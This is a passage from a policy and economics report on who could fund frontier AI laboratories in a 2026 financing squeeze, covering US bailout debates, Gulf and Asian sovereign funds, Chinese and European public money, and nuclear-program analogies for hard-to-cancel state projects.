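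The department has instead relied on companies to pay for much of its newest computing power. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two supercomputers in Tennessee. The department hosts the machines, which both sides use, and the companies provide much of the capital. A capital crunch could therefore also reduce the computing power available to government scientists.

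Later budgets may be more generous, but these sums would have to grow about a hundredfold to replace OpenAI's investors. The $470 million for the Energy Department would cover about four days of OpenAI's losses.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

People who want the government to pay for frontier AI often compare it with the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Annual spending on each peaked at about 0.4% of US GDP. With GDP now around $32 trillion, the same share would be about $130 billion a year. NASA's entire budget peaked at about 0.7% of GDP in 1966.

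| Program or cost | Share of GDP | Yearly cost in today's economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| Apollo program, peak year | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| All of NASA, 1966 | 0.7% | about $225 billion |
| Five hyperscalers' capex | 2.9% | $922 billion |
| Five hyperscalers' combined cash shortfall | 0.4% | $127 billion |
| The same, if Microsoft keeps its surplus | 0.6% | $202 billion |
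| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss | 0.14% | $44 billion |

(The last four rows multiply the latest quarter by four.)

Even a program the size of the Manhattan Project would be far too small to replace the hyperscalers' capex. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) made a similar comparison in March, when their 2026 capex was on course to exceed the peaks of both programs as a share of GDP. But the government wouldn't have to replace all of that capex, because the hyperscalers can pay for most of it from their own cash flow. About $130 billion a year would close the combined gap between their capex and cash flow at the latest rate, or cover OpenAI's losses about three times over.

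The $130 billion a year would buy much less if the government started from scratch. A one-gigawatt data center costs $41 billion, so the money would pay for about three a year, and they would take around two years to build. In a crunch, the government could get more for its money by renting existing chips or keeping a laboratory open.

The government could afford to cover OpenAI's losses, which would add around 0.6% to the about $7 trillion it spends each year. But it already borrows well over a trillion dollars a year, and it would have to borrow this money too or take it from other spending. According to Semafor, the administration in 2025 dropped an earlier plan for a sovereign wealth fund because of worries about the national debt.

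The two historical programs also had a public purpose from the start. Congress funded Apollo to land people on the Moon, and the government owned the result. Voters might see a payment to OpenAI as a rescue of its investors, even if it cost much less.

### The arguments for and against a rescue

Supporters of public help mostly point to national security. Friar cited the need to stay ahead of China, and Trump says Nvidia and Huang's leadership of it matter for the same reason. If every American lab stopped training better models while China continued, the government might lose military and intelligence tools that it couldn't quickly replace.

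That is a reason to keep at least one strong American lab, but not any particular one. As long as Google can pay for Gemini from its own business, the United States can lose OpenAI and still have a frontier developer. The case for saving a specific lab is stronger if the military depends on its models or if the only willing buyer is foreign.

Matthew Scherer, who wrote the Open Markets Institute report, rejects the security argument entirely. He argues that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and that a technology company's collapse wouldn't spread the way a bank's can. His claim about strategic importance is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to put export controls on Anthropic's models. His claim that a collapse wouldn't spread is more persuasive for a single laboratory, whose chips and customers can move to a competitor, than for a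 collapse that also hits the companies' lenders.

Progressive Democrats want Congress to rule out AI-related bailouts in advance. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, led the drafting of a resolution that became public on 28 October. The resolution, as quoted in Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, would have Congress refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing collapse because of AI, and instead help the Americans those companies harm.

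The refusal also covers financial institutions, so it would apply to a bank or insurer that had lent too much to data centers. That would be the hardest part to stick to, because a failing bank can stop lending to companies that have nothing to do with AI. The resolution wouldn't be binding. Casar wants an early vote so that every member has to take a public position.

Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that refusing a bailout would also help Democrats win a lasting majority. Hauser directs the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group whose *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats on 20 November to rule out public funds under any circumstances. He said the public had already subsidized the industry enough and should give it "not one dollar more", according to Common Dreams' *Not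 One Dollar*.

Some conservatives agree with them on bailouts. Horowitz argues that lenders and investors should take the losses, and that each commitment Washington makes now will make a later bailout harder to refuse. Economists call a version of this problem *moral hazard*. If lenders expect the government to repay them, they charge risky companies too little interest, and a rescue becomes more likely.

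Some Republican senators have also been skeptical of government stakes. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the idea a "head-scratcher" in June. John Kennedy of Louisiana said he trusted the heads of AI companies "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom". But these are individual opinions, and neither senator was voting on a rescue during a crash.

### The charge of an indirect bailout

Some critics think a rescue has already begun in less visible forms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that a bailout was "arguably already underway" (Myers West, in *AI and the American Dream*).

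Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block. An *overt* bailout gives a company cash or a guarantee, while a *covert* one props it up through looser rules, lower taxes or protection from competition. They count these measures as covert help:

- In the summer of 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, signaled that it would exempt some data-center debt from key requirements.
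- On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- Also in November the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make it easier to build data centers and the power lines that serve them. The House hadn't yet voted on it.

Of these measures, the SEC's change affects funding most directly, because it makes data-center debt easier to package and sell. Liability limits could save a laboratory money after a serious incident, but they wouldn't help it cover its current expenses. Faster permits help companies that have money to build, but they could add to the surplus of computing power if demand fell.

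Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer have a better argument about electricity bills. The Senate bill only requires the local utility to obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that it can recover the cost of new power lines from the data center's owner or operator, which is often a shell company. It doesn't make the developer pay in advance.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for one data center. The owner pays back $300 million and then goes bankrupt, and the utility collects another $100 million from a deposit. Unless the utility finds another large customer for the lines, it has to recover the remaining $600 million from its other customers or its shareholders. If it charges its customers, the public bears part of the loss without Congress voting for a bailout. How likely that is depends on how large a deposit or other guarantee regulators require from data center owners.

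Much of this case comes from a small group of people. Gyauch-Lewis also wrote the essay with Hauser, and Scherer wrote the Open Markets Institute's report, so their publications don't independently confirm one another. They also define a bailout broadly enough to include laws the administration might have wanted even without a funding squeeze.

### A public cloud from stranded data centers

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wants Congress to let AI companies and their lenders take their losses. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress then turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud, meaning computing power that the government owns or controls. Congress would also fund public-interest AI research that companies had stopped paying for. If the government did help a company, Ramzanali would demand something in return, such as shares for the public.

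After a crash, the government could buy finished data centers for much less than it would cost to build new ones. If a one-gigawatt site that cost $41 billion to build sold for a fifth of that, the government would pay $8.2 billion. Running it would cost about another $1.5 billion a year, using the figures for the invented Fernhill Compute. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national computing resource for AI researchers. Buying the one stranded site would cost more than three times as much.

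The government would have to move quickly, because chips lose much of their value within a few years. It would also have to outbid private buyers such as Google, which might take over a site it had already guaranteed. A data center is stranded only if nobody wants it at a price its lenders will accept, perhaps because it has no power supply, which would also be a problem for a public cloud.

The government has little authority to seize a site. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without Congress's approval. Even with that approval, the Constitution requires the government to pay the owners fair compensation.

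A public cloud wouldn't necessarily continue frontier development. University researchers could use it for thousands of small projects, which might improve algorithms but wouldn't produce a successor to the largest models. The government would have to reserve much of the cloud's capacity for a single project to train one, and hire a team that could run it. Scientists waiting for computing time, and the members of Congress who represent them, would probably object.

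### What the midterms change

From January, Democrats can block any rescue that needs a new law, because they won both chambers of Congress in November. By 4 November they had at least 228 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 Senate seats, counting allied independents, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026).

Democrats can't easily pass a ban on bailouts. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach limits to the annual government funding bills, so that Trump would have to accept the limits or risk a shutdown. They can also investigate any deal he makes without them. Primack expects a stake in Nvidia to draw scrutiny from both parties.

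The current Congress could still act before January, but it has no known proposal to fund a laboratory. After that, Trump would have to rely mainly on money and powers already in law, as he did with Intel. President George W. Bush went further in December 2008. After the Senate blocked loans to US carmakers, he lent General Motors and Chrysler money from a $700 billion fund that Congress had approved for the financial system. No fund of that size exists today that a president could plausibly redirect to AI.

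A broad crash could change Democrats' minds. In September 2008 the House, which they controlled, rejected a $700 billion financial rescue. US stocks fell by almost 9% that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. If OpenAI ran out of money while the rest of the economy was healthy, Democrats could easily refuse to help. Refusing would be much harder if banks and pension funds were failing too, but even then they could rescue the lenders and let the AI labs fail.

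## Money from sovereign funds and other governments

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, could keep a lab the size of OpenAI funded during a capital crunch, but they couldn't replace the hyperscalers' spending. Middle Eastern and North African funds are investing about $41 billion a year in technology of all kinds. That is nearly as much as OpenAI loses in a year, but less than a twentieth of the five hyperscalers' annual capex.

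A Western capital crunch would probably hurt Chinese labs less than American ones, because Chinese labs get most of their money in China. Europe, Japan and South Korea have so far committed too little to pay for frontier training.

### What a state gets for its money

A state can buy shares in a laboratory, build data centers within its borders, or pay for guaranteed access to computing power. Only newly issued shares give the laboratory cash it can spend as it likes. In 2024, a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so the money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic.

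An AI lab that uses a foreign data center doesn't have to borrow to build its own, but it usually still owes rent. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is building Stargate UAE, which Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* describes as OpenAI's first large campus outside the United States. If OpenAI stopped paying, another tenant could use the campus.

Some investors make their funding conditional on where a company gets its computing. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, says its planned venture fund will invest only in companies that use Saudi data centers for part of their computing or employ people in the country, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. Suppose a similar investor puts $50 million into the hypothetical Alder Labs, enough to cover its losses for a year, but requires it to spend $20 million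 of that in the investor's data centers. If those data centers charge 25% more than others, Alder gets only $16 million worth of computing for its $20 million, so the investment is worth $46 million to Alder.

Access to another country's models is harder to guarantee. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the US government put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

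### What the funds have paid so far

MGX, which Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024, owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. It helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, but hasn't said how much of either total it contributed.

GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, paid a little over $4.5 billion for Anthropic shares worth about $15 billion at the IPO price, according to Chong, in *‘IPO and beyond’*. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's stake had gained about $20 billion by the end of the first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. If MGX paid the same average price as GIC, its stake cost roughly $7 billion. But MGX also bought shares in the IPO, at a higher price than in earlier rounds, so the true cost could be quite different.

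| Investor | Known or reported payments | Announced or planned |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Shares in three laboratories or their parents; sums undisclosed | Up to $10 billion of investments a year |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion for xAI shares, February 2026 | A $10 billion venture fund; up to 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic shares in 2025 and 2026; sums undisclosed | A $20 billion data-center venture with the investment firm Brookfield |
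| GIC (Singapore) | Over $4.5 billion for Anthropic shares | Will remain an investor after the IPO |

Nairametrics gives the figure for Humain's xAI shares, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports Qatar's latest investment.

Abu Dhabi relied on outside investors for the first time when MGX raised its AI fund, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). The fund has $49 billion of commitments, which investors in such funds normally pay over several years. It could therefore keep investing for some time after a crash, even without new commitments, although it has already used some of the money to invest in 14 companies.

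Humain's money comes mostly from the Saudi state. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign fund, owns 51% of it. The state oil company Aramco bought the other 49% for $2.6 billion, as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported on 1 November. On 9 November, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported financing from Infra, the national infrastructure fund.

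Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), gives two possible explanations for the Aramco deal. Saudi Arabia may be organizing its energy, finance and technology companies behind one AI industry, or Humain may be struggling to attract private investors. Both may be true, but so far the state is mainly moving the risk between its own companies. At $41 billion a gigawatt, the 3 gigawatts Humain wants by 2030 would cost $123 billion, of which Aramco's payment would cover about 2%.

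### How much they could invest

MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. The five hyperscalers spend $10 billion in about four days, and the same amount would cover OpenAI's adjusted losses for just under three months.

Middle Eastern and North African sovereign investors invested a total of $102 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost 30% of it in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026). At that pace they would invest $136 billion over the full year.

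| Yearly rate | Amount |
|---|---|
| MGX's planned maximum | $10 billion |
| Regional funds' technology investments | about $41 billion |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss | $44 billion |
| Five hyperscalers' combined cash shortfall | $127 billion |
| Regional funds' investments in all sectors | $136 billion |
| Five hyperscalers' capex | $922 billion |

So these funds could just about cover the hyperscalers' current shortfall if they stopped buying airports, power companies and everything else, which they won't do. But they can make very large single investments. PIF put $28.8 billion into the video-game company Electronic Arts in December 2025, according to Rai, in *UAE’s Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026*. That was about four-fifths of PIF's total for the year, which Khaleej Times' *Gulf sovereign funds defy Iran war jitters, commit record Dh198 billion* (2026)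 puts at $36.2 billion. The same money would have covered OpenAI's losses for nearly eight months.

The region's sovereign wealth funds could also sell assets. They manage $6.1 trillion, so $44 billion is only 0.7% of the total. But they put 45% of their new investments into the United States, and a crash there would reduce the value of the assets they would be selling.

### Oil revenue and export licenses

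How much the Gulf states can invest depends on how much oil and gas they can export, and the war between the United States and Iran has closed the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some oil by pipeline to ports outside the Gulf, but Qatar and Kuwait can't. Khaleej Times reports a budget deficit of $23.1 billion for Kuwait and $5.8 billion for Qatar. Qatar may have to withdraw money from its sovereign fund for the first time.

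Even so, Martin (2026), in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*, expected the year to be one of the busiest ever for Gulf funds. He wrote in early October, before the squeeze in AI financing had fully developed, and the nine-month investment figures end before the squeeze began.

A serious AI crash could also reduce oil revenue if it caused a recession. The price of oil fell from more than $140 a barrel to less than $40 in the second half of 2008. A country that exports 2 million barrels a day loses about $14.6 billion a year for every $20 fall in the price, which is more than MGX plans to invest.

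The Gulf's data centers need American chips as well as money. In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE an export status that lets G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027. Saudi Arabia doesn't have that status. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, a consultancy, told Hancock that G42 and Humain want outside investors partly to keep their access to American technology. G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to US companies, but its search for investors doesn't necessarily mean that Abu Dhabi is short of money.

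This dependence also gives the Gulf a reason to pay for AI in the United States. Under a 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to finance American data centers at least as large as those it builds at home. MGX plans to invest up to 80% of its portfolio in US projects, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026).

### Do sovereign funds buy when others won't?

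The OpenAI round suggests that they do, up to a point. In early October, MGX was discussing investing up to $10 billion jointly with other UAE funds, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 November, after OpenAI had lowered its target, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported that the UAE group would probably be the largest investor, with several billion dollars. SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing investing hundreds of millions. MGX took part in the first $11 billion of the round, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

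MGX and its partners therefore stayed when other investors hesitated, but they didn't supply all the money OpenAI still needed. OpenAI had $15 billion by mid-November and was still looking for the remaining $5 billion on 1 December. The UAE group could have supplied it by investing the full $10 billion it originally discussed, unless it had already invested that much. MGX also owned OpenAI shares before the round, so unlike a new investor, it had a reason to protect their value. The price was still nearly 50% above March's, so the group wasn't buying at the bottom of a crash.

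Sovereign funds made much riskier investments in Western banks in 2007 and 2008:

| Fund | Investment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | $7.5 billion in Citigroup, November 2007 | Had to take shares at $31.83 each, starting in 2010, when they traded at about $4 |
| Temasek (Singapore) | $4.4 billion in Merrill Lynch, December 2007, and more later | Sold in early 2009 at a loss of billions |
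| GIC | $6.9 billion in Citigroup, January 2008 | Sold about half in 2009 at a profit of $1.6 billion |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | $3 billion in Citigroup, January 2008 | Sold for $4.1 billion in December 2009 |

Abu Dhabi and GIC invested in the same bank two months apart, but on different terms. GIC held preferred shares, and in 2009 it exchanged them for ordinary ones at $3.25 each. A million dollars bought about 308,000 shares at that price, but only about 31,000 at the price Abu Dhabi paid. Abu Dhabi received 11% interest a year until it received its shares, which recovered part of its loss.

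This money was not enough to save Citigroup, which needed $45 billion from the US government in late 2008. Barclays, however, arranged that autumn to raise up to £7.3 billion, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and avoided a British government rescue.

A sovereign fund guided by the experience of Citigroup would probably demand preferred shares or convertible debt from a failing laboratory, at the expense of the laboratory's founders and staff. The fund would also be less certain of what it was rescuing, because OpenAI would still need money for its next model, whereas Citigroup had a large, long-established business that could become profitable again after the crisis.

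### Who pays for Chinese AI

China's largest technology companies fund much of the country's AI from their own businesses, but they spend less than their American competitors. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, or about $17 billion a year. That is a third of what Alphabet spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Chinese companies may also need outside money, since Tencent's free cash flow is negative.

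China's central government supports the industry mainly through investment funds. It set up a 344 billion yuan (nearly $50 billion) chip fund in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan AI fund in early 2025. The chip fund pays for factories and equipment, so only a small part of the country's public AI money goes directly to the laboratories.

Local governments can reduce a laboratory's bills without buying shares. Several cities offer computing vouchers, which refund part of the cost of renting chips. If a city refunded 30% of Alder's $100 million computing bill, Alder's yearly loss would fall from $50 million to $20 million.

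Some provinces also subsidize electricity for data centers that use Chinese chips, by as much as half, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. Part of the subsidy only makes up for the chips' lower efficiency. If a Chinese chip needs 50% more electricity for the same work, halving the price cuts the bill by only a quarter. Reuters reported that month that the government had told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese chips. This helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but until their chips catch up, laboratories may get less computing for the same money.

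### Would a Western crunch reach China?

The squeeze of autumn 2026 doesn't seem to have stopped DeepSeek from raising money. In October, while OpenAI was lowering its target, DeepSeek was reportedly close to raising $12 billion, and it raised about $15 billion. Its investors include state-owned telephone companies. It has few American investors to lose, because US rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese AI since January 2025.

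Other Chinese laboratories are more exposed. In January 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, where share prices often follow those in New York. A US recession would also reduce Chinese exports and the tax revenue that pays for local subsidies. If American laboratories published less research or released fewer new models, Chinese ones would have less to learn from.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could come out ahead. In its scenario, American companies raise prices and turn to military contracts, while Chinese companies sell cheap, openly available models to the rest of the world. Countries that build these models into public services then find it expensive to switch. Chatham House thinks China could withstand the shock because its AI industry draws on state investment, subsidies and private capital, but gives no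 figures for them.

The argument partly depends on its claim that language models' performance had plateaued. If newer models are barely better, customers have little reason to pay more for them. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite British government tests in which, over the eighteen months to early 2026, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated cyberattack to completing more than half of it. If a lack of funding causes a crash while models are still improving, American companies could still have better products to sell.

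China's best open models trail the leading American ones on the same kind of task. In July 2026, British and US government testers tried Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten.

A crunch that slowed only the United States would give China time to catch up:

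months to catch up = current gap in months / (1 − new US pace / Chinese pace)

Suppose Chinese laboratories are eight months behind American ones and progress at the same pace. If flat spending cut the US pace to 53% of its former level while China's stayed the same, the Chinese laboratories would catch up in 8 / 0.47, or about 17 months. If the crunch slowed both countries equally, the gap would stay at eight months of work at the original pace and wouldn't close unless China later sped up. The 17-month estimate also assumes that China can get enough chips, which money alone can't guarantee under US export controls.

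Chatham House's case is stronger for the use of AI than for the development of frontier models. A crash would make chips cheaper to rent worldwide, and anyone could use them to run a free Chinese model. But American companies could compete by cutting prices, and Google could afford to do so for longer than OpenAI.

### Europe, Japan and South Korea

Announcements of public AI spending often include chip factories, training courses and help for small companies. Much less is available for training models at the frontier:

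| Government | Headline program | Money closest to frontier-scale training |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €30 billion for seven AI "gigafactories" | About €1 billion of public money committed by October 2026 |
| Japan | More than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI through fiscal 2030 | About ¥1 trillion over five years, as planned in December 2025 |
| South Korea | 150 trillion won growth fund for AI, chips and other industries | About 530 billion won for teams building national models, 2025 plan |

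The EU's gigafactories would be large computing centers, but at $41 billion a gigawatt, €1 billion buys only a few dozen megawatts (EU figures from Stanciuc). Japan's plan comes to a little over $1 billion a year, and South Korea's program equals about three days of OpenAI's losses.

France has a larger project with foreign money. MGX, the state investment bank Bpifrance and the French laboratory Mistral have announced a campus of up to 3 gigawatts, where Mistral would have priority access. The campus would give Europe far more computing power for training than the EU has paid for, but part of the funding would depend on Abu Dhabi.

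Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries can't afford to train models at the leaders' pace. They recommend that governments secure the means to run models themselves, share computing power with their neighbors and keep open models as a fallback. A country that did so could keep using AI if its foreign suppliers ran out of money, but it would still depend on others to develop better models.

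## Whether AI would become as hard to cancel as state nuclear programs

A government that took over funding frontier AI might find it hard to stop. Japan kept a reactor for 22 years although it ran for only 250 days, and the United States kept funding another reactor for six years after its president tried to cancel it. AI has few of the features that kept those programs going, and governments have cut off funding for AI research several times without much trouble. AI would become harder to cancel if one government became the main funder, kept the work secret and set up an agency to run it.

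### Why funders keep paying for losing projects

In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that companies in socialist economies rarely closed, however much they lost, because they expected the state to cover their losses. He called this a *soft budget constraint*. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) applies the term to any funder that can't hold an organization to a fixed budget, including a private bank.

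A government may keep a failing company open to save jobs. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder who cares only about money can end up doing the same. To illustrate its two-period model, suppose a funder pays $1 billion for a project that should take one year, then learns that it needs a second year and another $1 billion. The finished project will be worth $3 billion if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Close supervision costs $500 million and raises the chance that it works from 30% to 60%.

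| | Stop | Finish, with close supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Still to spend | nothing | $1.5 billion |
| Expected value | nothing | $1.8 billion |
| Expected result overall | −$1 billion | −$0.7 billion |

If the funder had known how long the project would take, it would never have started it. But once the first $1 billion is spent, finishing loses less money than stopping, as with a half-built data center. The manager knew from the start that the project was slow and could predict that the funder would pay for the second year. The manager therefore had no reason to believe a threat to stop the project, although a believable threat would have kept the manager from proposing it.

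Splitting the money between two funders can make the threat believable. Suppose the first funder can't afford the second year, and the second funder can't see how well the first has supervised the project. To break even on $1 billion with a 60% chance of success, the second funder must receive $1.67 billion if the project works, which leaves $1.33 billion for the first. Close supervision adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success, but that is now worth only $400 million to the first funder. This is less than the cost of supervising closely, so the first funder won't do it. The second funder expects this and refuses to invest $1 billion, because without close supervision the project is worth only $900 million on average.

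Managers who foresee the refusal don't propose slow projects. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that this also discourages slow projects that would eventually be very profitable. Training ever-larger AI models may be one such project.

Independent laboratories now depend on many investors, each of whom can refuse to invest more, as some did with OpenAI in autumn 2026. If a single government or hyperscaler replaced those investors in a crunch, it could watch the work closely and afford to continue it. A rescue could therefore soften a laboratory's budget constraint for years after the crunch ended.

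Competition between laboratories makes this less likely. Maskin describes a model by the economist Ilya Segal in which a monopolist stays unprofitable on purpose to get a subsidy. Suppose a country has only one laboratory, and the government would pay up to $8 billion a year to keep its services. The laboratory could earn $1 billion by cutting its costs. If it leaves them alone, it loses $2 billion but can bargain for half of the $8 billion, for a net gain of $2 billion. With several laboratories, one that waits for a subsidy may never get it, because the government can rely on the others. David Sacks used much the same reasoning when he ruled out a bailout in 2025.

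### Three nuclear programs

The funder in the two-period model would stop if finishing cost more than the result was worth. Governments sometimes continue even then, for political reasons. Closing a program may save each taxpayer a dollar or two but eliminate thousands of jobs in a few towns, so the towns lobby much harder than the taxpayers. If the program is spread over many districts, many legislators will defend it. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether the program is still needed, and a military program has no sales figures to show it is failing. The agency in charge usually knows the most about the program, but its managers may lose their jobs if they recommend closing it. Closing a program can also make a large bill due sooner, and a minister can leave that bill to a successor by keeping the program open.

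The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear that Germany would build one. The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, but the Americans didn't know that. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg that proved Germany had no bomb, according to their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who is quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project that December and explained why in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). Officials forbade him to discuss his departure with colleagues, according to IEER, an American research institute. It adds that military planners had apparently rejected Germany as the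 first target by May 1943, without the scientists knowing.

The Manhattan Project continued partly because the United States was still at war with Japan, but past spending also weighed on officials. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned President Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and that its leaders would face relentless investigation if it failed.

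Japan built the Monju reactor to produce more plutonium than it used and so reduce the country's need for imported fuel. Monju started up in 1994, leaked sodium coolant the next year and stood idle until May 2010. A few months later, refueling equipment fell into the reactor vessel, and Monju never ran again. State auditors found that it had achieved 16% of its intended results at a cost of at least ¥1.13 trillion ($10.3 billion), according to The Japan Times (2018). That is about ¥4.5 billion for each day of operation. The auditors had commented on its research costs only once, in 2011. In 2015 the nuclear regulator declared the operator, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, unfit to run it. Restarting Monju and collecting the planned data would have taken another sixteen years and at least ¥540 billion, according to The Japan Times (2016). The government decided to scrap it in December 2016.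 Even then, the governor of Fukui, the prefecture where it stands, called the plan "totally unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *Local opposition to dismantling of Japanese fast reactor*.

Japan's fast reactor program outlasted its Monju reactor. Takubo (2017), in *Closing Japan's Monju fast breeder reactor*, reported that ministers said their policy of developing fast reactors "has not changed at all" and planned to join a French project instead. France shelved that project in 2019.

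Monju also shows how the cost of dismantling a reactor can distort the decision to close it. Dismantling Monju will take until fiscal 2047 and cost more than ¥375 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Monju decommissioning plan*. Spread over thirty years, that is ¥12.5 billion a year. Keeping the reactor cost ¥20 billion a year, according to DW's *Japan pulls plug on experimental nuclear reactor* (2016). The ¥375 billion leaves out staff and taxes, but closing Monju may still have saved money almost immediately. However, a minister who closed it had to announce the whole ¥375 billion at once.

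US President Jimmy Carter tried to stop the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee in 1977, but the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, ruled that the government couldn't lawfully use the reactor's construction money to curtail it (Comptroller General of the United States, *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project*, 1983). Carter complained that the government was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on an outdated project (American Presidency Project, *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*). His successor, Ronald Reagan, supported the reactor, as did Howard Baker, a powerful senator from Tennessee. *Perils of Clinch River*, an article from the early 1980s, describes how Baker fought off earlier attacks on the reactor but then faced conservatives who wanted to end federal subsidies. On 26 October 1983 the Senate rejected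 a further $1.5 billion for the reactor by 56 votes to 40. In December the Comptroller General let the Energy Department use leftover money to close the project.

The remaining cost of the Clinch River reactor rose even as the government spent more on it. At the end of 1980 the government had spent about $1 billion and needed another $2.2 billion, according to *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project*, by the GAO, the audit office headed by the Comptroller General. By September 1983 the government had spent $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion, according to the GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983). In the two-period model, past spending makes finishing more attractive because less remains to be paid. At Clinch River the remaining cost instead grew by $300 million, while shutting the project down would have cost less than $50 million,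 according to Sokolski's *Clinch River*.

In a last attempt to save the reactor, its supporters proposed that private investors supply $1 billion, with the government guaranteeing their tax benefits. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* called the plan "bogus", because taxpayers would still have paid for nearly everything. The League campaigned against the reactor, but its objection would also apply to an AI data center that private lenders financed with a public guarantee.

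The form of funding also affected how easily a project could be canceled. Clinch River needed new money from Congress every year, and the Energy Department could invoke a termination clause once Congress stopped providing it. A loan guarantee would be harder to end because the government has to honor it even if Congress later changes its mind. If the government wanted to be able to stop supporting AI, yearly contracts would be safer than guarantees, though they would reassure lenders less.

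American utilities, which had to borrow to build reactors and recover the cost from customers, cancelled more than 100 reactor orders from the 1970s onward as financing and construction became more expensive and demand for power grew more slowly. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal company that gets most of its money from electricity sales, also cancelled several reactors, including some on which it had spent billions. So public ownership alone doesn't protect a project from cancellation if customers have to pay for it.

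### When governments stopped paying for AI

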